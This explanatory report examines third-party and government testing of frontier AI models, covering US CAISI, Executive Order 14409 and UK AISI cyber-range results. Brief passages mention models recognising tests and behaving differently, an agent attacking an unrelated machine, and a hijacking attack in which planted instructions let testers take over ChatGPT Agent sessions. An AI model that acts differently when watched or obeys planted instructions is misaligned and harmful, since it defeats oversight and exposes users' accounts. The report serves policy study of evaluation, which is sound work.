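# Government-encouraged third-party AI testing: what independent evaluation can and cannot establish

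## What third-party AI testing is and how it could justify trust

Third-party AI testing is the examination of an AI model, or of the company that built it, by a body that neither built the model nor plans to buy it. That body may be a government institute, a nonprofit research group, a university laboratory or a commercial auditor. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. So far, governments have mostly asked developers to allow outside testing rather than required it. Nearly everyone is unable to inspect these models themselves, and governments hope that competent outside testing will give people a good reason to trust a model or to withhold trust.

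The terms first-, second- and third-party testing come from product certification. A developer that tests its own model does first-party testing. A customer that tries the model before signing a contract does second-party testing. For example, a bank might run a chatbot on a year of old complaints. The bank has no reason to overstate the chatbot's quality, but it is testing for its own needs and doesn't have to report the results to anyone else. A third party is not involved in the sale. A government can be either a second or a third party. A defence ministry that tests a model it wants to use is a customer, even if another agency of the same government tests models on the public's behalf.

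Nobody has better access to a model than its developer, so third-party testing needs justifying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for it. First, developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems, and close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Second, developers judge safety while competing for market position, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that a company can cut back its internal safety work when priorities shift, and that outsiders will see little of this. Brundage and his co-authors have an interest in third-party testing, since several work for organisations that carry out such assessments or plausibly would, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

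To verify is to confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. In this field, an evaluation is usually a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. An audit checks an organisation's controls and claims against a stated standard and ends in a formal opinion. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), certification often follows an audit. It is formal public recognition that the company met the standard. An evaluation can produce a result without an agreed standard, but that result cannot be a pass or a fail.

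### Four objects of assessment

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks. They could examine at least four different things, and they could not infer the answer about one from the answer about another.

Third-party testers could measure a model's capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. This usually means switching off its protections and using prompts, tools, training or computing time to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They could study how the model tends to behave when nobody is pushing it toward harm, for instance whether an agent given a routine maintenance job attacks a machine unrelated to that job. They could attack its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep malicious users from exploiting its capabilities. Or they could examine the company's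 practices instead of the model, including who can overrule the safety team, how easily a thief could copy the model, and whether staff follow the written policy.

The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that polls on AI policy, recounts how Anthropic handled Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model could find and exploit security holes in common software, so the company let only selected organisations use it, for defensive work. A test of the model's capability alone could not have shown whether these restrictions worked.

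The opposite mistake is to feel reassured about a company because its public product behaves well. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole by one component an abstraction error, and they point out that a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it. This seems right, and it means that pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, may still come after the risk has begun if the company already uses the model on its own systems.

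### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of trust from organisational psychology. To trust another party is to be willing to be vulnerable to its actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. Trustworthiness then consists of the ability, goodwill and integrity that would justify this willingness. The paper also separates actual from perceived trustworthiness, because users of an opaque system can judge it only by how trustworthy it seems.

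People may rely on a system that will fail them or avoid one that would have served them well. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, counts both as harm. "Increasing public trust in AI", a common phrase in policy documents, is therefore a poor goal as it stands. Scharowski, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, states a better one, which is to match both trust and distrust to a system's trustworthiness.

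Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all new models are safe enough to release and that a tester passes 95% of the safe ones. If the tester also passes 90% of the unsafe ones, a pass should raise a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to about 51%. If the tester passes only 10% of the unsafe ones, a pass should raise that confidence to about 90%. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on the tester's ability and willingness to fail unsafe models. The certificate looks the same in both cases. If the public trusts both equally, its trust does not track safety, and the weak test has probably done more harm than having no test.

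### Five conditions for a meaningful result

The weight a pass deserves depends on whether the tester would have found a problem if the model had one, and whether anyone outside would have heard about it. Five conditions follow from this.

1. Competence. The tester has to be good enough to find the problem. This takes skilled people, money for elicitation, and tests that measure what they claim to measure. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is undergoing a test, makes the job harder because the model may then behave differently, and even a well-run test samples only some of the situations a model will meet.

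2. Access. A tester with an ordinary customer account sees what a customer sees. Firmer conclusions require the model without its safeguards, its internal workings, training records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the low end the auditor largely takes the company's information as given; at the top the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. On their account, then, no audit of a frontier developer in January 2026 could exclude the possibility that the developer was lying to the auditor.

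3. Independence. The tester should have no financial, political or career reason to prefer one result. Brundage's group wants disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and industry. Independence is a matter of degree. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, holds up METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as an example of what good outside testing looks like, and mentions in the same breath that it receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with.

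4. Freedom to report. Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some contracts include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from the published report. The removed passage might be a recipe for an attack or it might be an embarrassment, and a reader has no way to tell.

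5. Consequences for a bad result. Somebody has to fix the model, delay it, restrict it or stop it. When the White House was considering a federal review of new models in May 2026, one option would not necessarily have blocked a release, and Hatheway objected that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight. Legal force is not the only kind of consequence, however. British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. The weakness of that arrangement is that the developer decides whether to bother.

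Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. A highly skilled team with full access to a model cannot inform the public if its contract forbids it to publish, although the developer may still learn a lot.

### Why governments encourage testing and do not do it all themselves

Aviation and medicine have regulators that can compel compliance, and a government that took frontier AI seriously could in principle create one for it. There are four common reasons for not creating one.

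The most solid argument for third-party testing is that governments lack the people and computing power to do it themselves. According to Hatheway, nearly 80% of global AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Governments keep an advantage in one area, national security, where the relevant knowledge is often classified and private testers cannot get it.

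Testing also has to keep up with developers, who constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A test written into statute would become outdated just as quickly, and legislatures rarely repeal laws. Thorough testing also exposes trade secrets about how a company builds its models, as well as details that would help an attacker, so a government without inspection powers has to negotiate for access, partly by promising confidentiality.

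The last reason is competition, between companies and between countries. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and Hatheway describes an American administration whose stated policy is global technological dominance and whose fear of falling behind China discourages anything that seems likely to slow AI development. But competition is also the best argument for making testing mandatory. Testing takes money and time, so a careful developer that volunteers for it loses ground to a careless one that does not, and the public remains exposed to the careless developer's products. Economists call a version of this problem the market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will not pay extra for good ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI products whose reliability and safety users cannot check.

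Together, these reasons explain why governments cannot do all the testing themselves today, but they do much less to explain why governments could not require it. The law requires audits of company accounts, for example, and private firms carry them out. The shortage of public expertise is also partly a result of funding choices, and Hatheway proposes to address it by funding a network of independent institutes with their own computing resources.

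### Anthropic's case for testing, and what came of it

In March 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, an early and unusually full argument for such testing from a company that would have to undergo it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy already committed the company to testing its models for dangerous uses and deploying only those that passed. The essay calls this kind of testing insufficient because it depends on decisions that individual private companies make about themselves.

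In an essay, Anthropic proposed a testing regime with two stages that would cover only the largest systems. Companies would first run a fast, broad set of automated tests, tuned to miss as little as possible even if that meant more false alarms. Anything suspicious would then get a slower examination, probably with human experts doing the elicitation. Private firms, universities and governments would share the work, with governments running a small number of national security tests. Countries might also agree to accept each other's test results or certificates. The essay acknowledges a tension between accuracy and ease of use, since an inaccurate test achieves nothing even if it is easy to run, while an accurate test that is hard to run favours rich companies.

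Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement for deploying a model widely. It wanted a period of practice runs first, and said it was looking for the minimum workable policy. This was a softer position than it had taken nine months earlier. In a comment to the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, Anthropic (2023) had asked the government to require external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, before advanced models are released.

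Of the five conditions, the essay addresses competence best. It barely discusses access or who controls publication, and it uses a loose idea of independence. Its examples of third parties include Gryphon Scientific, a firm that Anthropic itself had hired to build tests. On consequences, the essay includes Anthropic's promise to change how it deploys a model found to have dangerous capabilities.

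The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both tested models before release. CAISI is a unit of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. By May 2026, Hatheway reports, it had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A broadly trusted, industry-wide testing regime has developed more slowly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments still relied on public information and public products. In June, federal proposals still differed on whether review before release should be voluntary or required, and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

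The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, lists several proposals: audits of particular uses, private verification organisations that would certify models, a single semi-independent tester, government approval before release, and outside evaluators embedded within AI companies. It warns that a badly built system could miss the most consequential risks or do more to protect companies than people. As an example, it cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' practices much.

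### What the public says it wants

Americans have little trust in AI, and most want it independently tested. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that trust in AI remained low, and Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had become less favourable after two years of improvement. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% favoured independent review before deployment and 80% favoured giving the federal government power to block a risky system.

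Numbers near 90% deserve some suspicion, because Verasight asked people whether they supported each rule, apparently without mentioning a drawback or an alternative, and few people oppose safety in the abstract. Polls that made respondents choose between options found smaller but still large majorities. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% none. AIPI found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Advocacy groups that favour regulation commissioned both polls, but a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project also found majorities for independent expert testing.

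The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked Americans who should determine the development of very advanced AI (FLI, 2025). International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and the companies developing the technology came fourth.

None of this tells us whether people would believe a test result once they had it. For that, experiments are better evidence.

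### Whether labels raise trust

Ordinary people will not read an evaluation report, so researchers have mostly tested certification labels as a simpler substitute. In an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people, surveyed a census-representative sample of 302, and concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness effectively.

The largest reported effects come from de Almeida and colleagues, who ran three experiments on fictional AI systems. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with a system called MyJob. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with a short explanation, and others saw no label. The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI. The third used only the detailed label and compared high-stakes systems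 (job and university applications) with low-stakes ones (music and television recommendations). Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their cognitive trust (whether the system seemed competent), their affective trust (whether it seemed to care about them) and their intention to use the system.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
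|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, convenience sample | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232, convenience sample | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232, convenience sample | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846, representative UK sample | Detailed | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

The figures are points gained over having no label, and all are statistically significant. Those for the third experiment apply to the low-stakes system; the high-stakes results did not differ significantly. The same detailed label raised cognitive trust by 2.6 points in the second experiment, among people recruited through social media, but by less than 0.8 in the third, which used a representative sample. The third experiment should, if anything, have exaggerated the label's effect, because its comparison group read an explicit statement that the system had not received a certification label. The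 smaller figures are therefore more reliable. People who had seen a labelled system also placed less cognitive trust in an unlabelled one, which gives companies a commercial reason to seek a label regardless of how good the evaluation behind it is.

Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which trust seals generally had no effect, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews other null results and a proposed explanation that labels raise trust in systems that seem doubtful, but not in those that already seem trustworthy enough. Perhaps the findings are consistent because a label's credibility depends on its issuer, and participants in de Almeida's third experiment read that a specialised foundation and a panel of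 experts backed the label. In the interviews of *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many people liked the idea of a central issuing body, while others wanted to see the certification criteria for themselves.

What people say about a system can also differ from what they do with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 participants. The stronger warnings slightly lowered moral trust in the chatbot (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and trust in its performance (by 0.11), but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Experience may matter more than any label. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial, second-hand summary of a 644-person study, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before people used a system. After they used it, its reliability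 influenced their trust most, and people were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did.

### Strong labels and empty ones

None of these experiments tested whether people respond more to a label backed by rigorous testing than to one backed by nothing, which is the important question for justifying trust. Their results are not encouraging.

Labels can change how much people trust a product. Pfeuffer showed 100 participants hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and the price people thought fair all rose with the grade. Products without a label scored about the same as those with an intermediate one, so participants didn't treat a missing label like a low grade. But the grades were invented for the experiment, and participants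 had no way to check whether they were deserved.

In de Almeida and colleagues' second experiment, the detailed label beat the simple label by 0.55 points on cognitive trust and 0.41 on affective trust. Both labels were invented, and the extra trust came from seven added lines of principles. A company with a weak audit could raise trust the same way. Wischnewski and colleagues found a related problem: their participants wanted verification of AI systems more than anything else a seal could offer, but understood verification seals the least.

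Outside AI, Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* reports that one in three British consumers surveyed fell for fake trust marks. The survey mixed three invented marks, including one from a non-existent electrical safety authority, with ten real ones. Amtivo sells certification, so the exact figure should carry little weight. Still, if many people cannot spot a fictitious electrical safety authority, they are unlikely to spot a weak evaluation of a frontier model. The job of separating good tests from bad therefore falls to the regulators, insurers, large customers and journalists who can read the full report and ask what the tester was allowed to see.

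## The US government's voluntary testing programme

In June 2026, White House officials told the government's testing unit to stop publishing its test reports, and regulators, insurers and journalists in the United States have had no new ones since. The unit still tests models before release, and leading developers still provide their models voluntarily.

### From two companies to five

The programme began under President Biden. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, these agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not include the other frontier developers or provide for public transparency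 about the tests. The institute published voluntarily, which made it easy to stop later.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its mandate also narrowed, and it concentrated on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on comparing American models with foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift in federal policy as a whole, away from questions such as whether a model's goals match human values and towards protecting AI from outside threats.

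On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the new mandate, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement did not name the models or give results.

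White House officials soon had the announcement taken down while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times that relies on unnamed sources. CAISI continued its testing.

### How a test works

A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model that the public cannot use yet. According to NIST's announcement, developers frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards hide what a model can do. If a tester asks the public version of a model to write code that breaks into a hospital's network, it will probably refuse, and the tester will not learn whether it could have written the code. With the safeguards off, the tester can see whether the code works. A thief who stole the model and stripped out its protections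 would have roughly this version.

To judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent is correct, an evaluator has to know the right answer, which is classified in the most dangerous cases. The 2026 agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback.

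CAISI then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do. CAISI can test the model again once it is on the market.

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. CAISI's engineers combined these flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

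CAISI's discovery of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent is good evidence that its staff are competent. A working attack is hard to dispute, and its value is clear without relying on the tester's general judgement. The discovery is much weaker evidence about the agent's safety, since finding two flaws does not rule out others. The public knows the details because OpenAI chose to publish them, in an account that reflected well on the company.

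Less is public about the testing of more recent models. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. An outsider cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing or the companies left out what it found.

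### Executive Order 14409

The White House began to take testing much more seriously after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft of the resulting order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft proposed 90 days of government access. President Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing ceremony in May, and on 2 June he signed a version that asked for 30 days.

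In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the president gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure.

1. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
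2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" who get the model early. A power company, for instance, could use it to find and patch holes in its own systems before attackers had a tool of the same strength.

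Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the general public might wait longer. Press reports usually describe them simply as the 30 days before a model's release.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify. The order does not mention CAISI. It gives NIST's director a consulting role and puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, in charge. OpenAI objected to this arrangement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company wanted CAISI, a civilian scientific body, to do the evaluating, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

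A final clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This is a smaller concession than it seems because, as Just Security points out, the order invokes no statute that would let the president lawfully create a licensing system.

The NSA can designate a model even if its developer declines to hand it over. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, says the NSA bases the designation on a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

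The agencies finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Many observers had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August, while companies without an invitation remained uninformed, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

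### Fable, GPT-5.6 and Astra

The government has intervened in or reviewed at least three releases since the order, and the first intervention was compulsory. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The government relented after weeks of talks, during which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards.

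CAISI had little to do with this. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its then director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision, according to Transformer, resulted from a contest for influence among White House aides, cabinet secretaries and business leaders.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, which Altman publicly called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman did not say what those changes were. He thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

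GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level for cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model, and noted that OpenAI could have refused: "But we of course did it." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said officials had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web (2026) called this a weaker assurance than it sounds, because the benchmark is classified and the order gave the government no power to require anything.

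Only Astra's release came after officials had completed the framework. The Fable shutdown rested on export control powers that long predated the order, and GPT-5.6 went through an improvised process. Still, critics on both left and right think these episodes show what the programme really is. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), dated the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the programme involuntary preapproval.

 

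*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same charge and argues that what happened to Anthropic works as a threat against every other developer.

The evidence that OpenAI gave way out of fear is circumstantial. The company may have agreed with the government's concerns, or wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer. But it had planned an open launch and dropped the plan because officials asked it to, two weeks after those officials had shown what they could do to a competitor. A company in that position would find it hard to say no, so the word "voluntary", though accurate about the order's legal force, is rather misleading about the choice developers face.

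These episodes also complicate the usual complaint that voluntary testing has no consequences. Fable's shutdown was severe, and customers who depended on the model lost it without warning. But nobody outside the process could connect the shutdown to a test result. CAISI had findings but little power to act on them, and the White House acted without publishing the findings that would have justified its decision.

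### CAISI's money, directors and reports

CAISI's budget is tiny for the job. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer estimates about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times as much money as Transformer's figure, and more than three times CAISI's staff.

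The shortage directly affects CAISI's competence. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that people able to test these models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI would benefit from more resources. A bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that amount.

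Leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director as well.

The instruction to stop publishing came in June. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials wanted CAISI to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. The agencies finished the framework in August, and Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication.

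By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 12 October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, so the details are uncertain.

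A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. This argument has some merit, because CAISI's evaluations had little influence in June, and testing is of little use if nobody consults the testers. Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money. The unit was never independent of politics, since it always answered to a cabinet secretary.

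The same office could end up approving releases and supervising the people who might show that an approval was a mistake. If the White House cleared a model and CAISI then found a serious flaw in it, publishing the flaw would embarrass the testers' own bosses. Keeping developers' money out of the programme would not remove this conflict of interest, because it doesn't arise from a developer paying its evaluator.

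### The administration's case and the critics'

The administration wants protection against AI-assisted hacking without slowing American companies down. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership as goals. When Trump rejected the 90-day draft, he said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, then one of his AI advisers, argued that a 30-day window lets laboratories comply without delaying their releases. That would be true if a company could run the review alongside its other preparations.

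There are also serious arguments for secrecy. If a benchmark for cyberattacks were published, attackers could learn what the government considers dangerous and possible, and developers could train their models on the test questions or to score just under the threshold. The NSA knows things about real attacks that it cannot share. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical details should stay classified.

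She objects that the government has hidden far more than these arguments require. For decades, it has published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which export controls apply, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. She thinks AI review could work the same way, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by a classified test. She acknowledges that a screen based on computing power alone would be easy to evade, because further training can make a model much more capable at little cost. But developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

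The choice of trusted partners raises another concern. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published criteria for joining them. Early access to a powerful hacking tool has defensive and commercial value. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told reporters that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The government's fight with Anthropic makes this a real possibility.

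The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, nobody outside the process has the expertise to notice. The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function each performs.

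This proposal would make errors in the benchmark more likely to be found, though it would take some time and money. It does less about political pressure, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and several of these centres depend on that department for contracts. An assessor in that position could safely tell the NSA that a test question was badly designed, but would need more courage to say that a model the president wanted released was dangerous.

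### What a secret test can tell the public

In the previous section's invented example, a pass raised a reader's confidence in a model from 50% to about 90% if the tester was strict, but only to 51% if the tester was lax. When the test is secret, the reader does not know whether the tester is strict or lax. If the two seem equally likely, a pass should raise confidence to about 66%. The NSA's test might be excellent, but the public has no way to check this and so cannot give the test credit for it.

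Because results are secret, the public hears about a review only when someone chooses to mention it. Brockman's statement about Astra is probably true, since officials could have contradicted him. But it is equally consistent with a month of intensive testing that found nothing alarming, a brief look, or officials finding a problem that they judged acceptable for the trusted partners.

Outsiders also catch mistakes in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so an agent that made a serious mistake along the way would pass. Outside researchers can spot this kind of error in a published method but not in a classified one, and the NSA's skill and good faith don't guarantee that someone inside the agency will catch it.

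The testing is still useful. OpenAI's users were safer after CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent, whether or not they knew about it. A government that knows what a model can do may also defend its networks better. But these benefits don't give the public any grounds for trusting the next model.

The government could give readers some grounds for judging the tests without publishing any test questions. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. If the figures showed, for example, that officials had reviewed twelve models and delayed three until the developers fixed something, readers would know that a model can fail. If all twelve had passed within a week, readers would have reason to question whether the test was useful.

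## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: what a capability result shows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, still publishes its results, and it usually explains how many times it ran a test, how much computing power it allowed and what went wrong. Readers can therefore judge how much a result shows, which nobody outside government can do for the classified American reviews.

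### Money and access, but no powers

The British government founded the institute in 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a paper the government published at the launch, justifies this partly on the grounds that governments have access to national security secrets and that developers' own safety research follows no common standard. The institute now tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards, and advises British and allied officials.

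AISI has the resources to test models well. It lists £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

But AISI has no regulatory powers, as Transformer notes. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let it test their models early under voluntary agreements. In IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claims that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He added that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary agreements stopped protecting the public.

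This access also depended on the US government. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. He promised stronger protections in the same speech. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, points out that the plans put no obligation on developers and set no timetable.

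AISI is fairly but not fully independent. The government funds it, so no developer can threaten its budget. But several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and it is part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

### Three finishes in ten attempts

In April 2026 AISI published a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. The range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and produces.

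AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Anthropic then gave AISI a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

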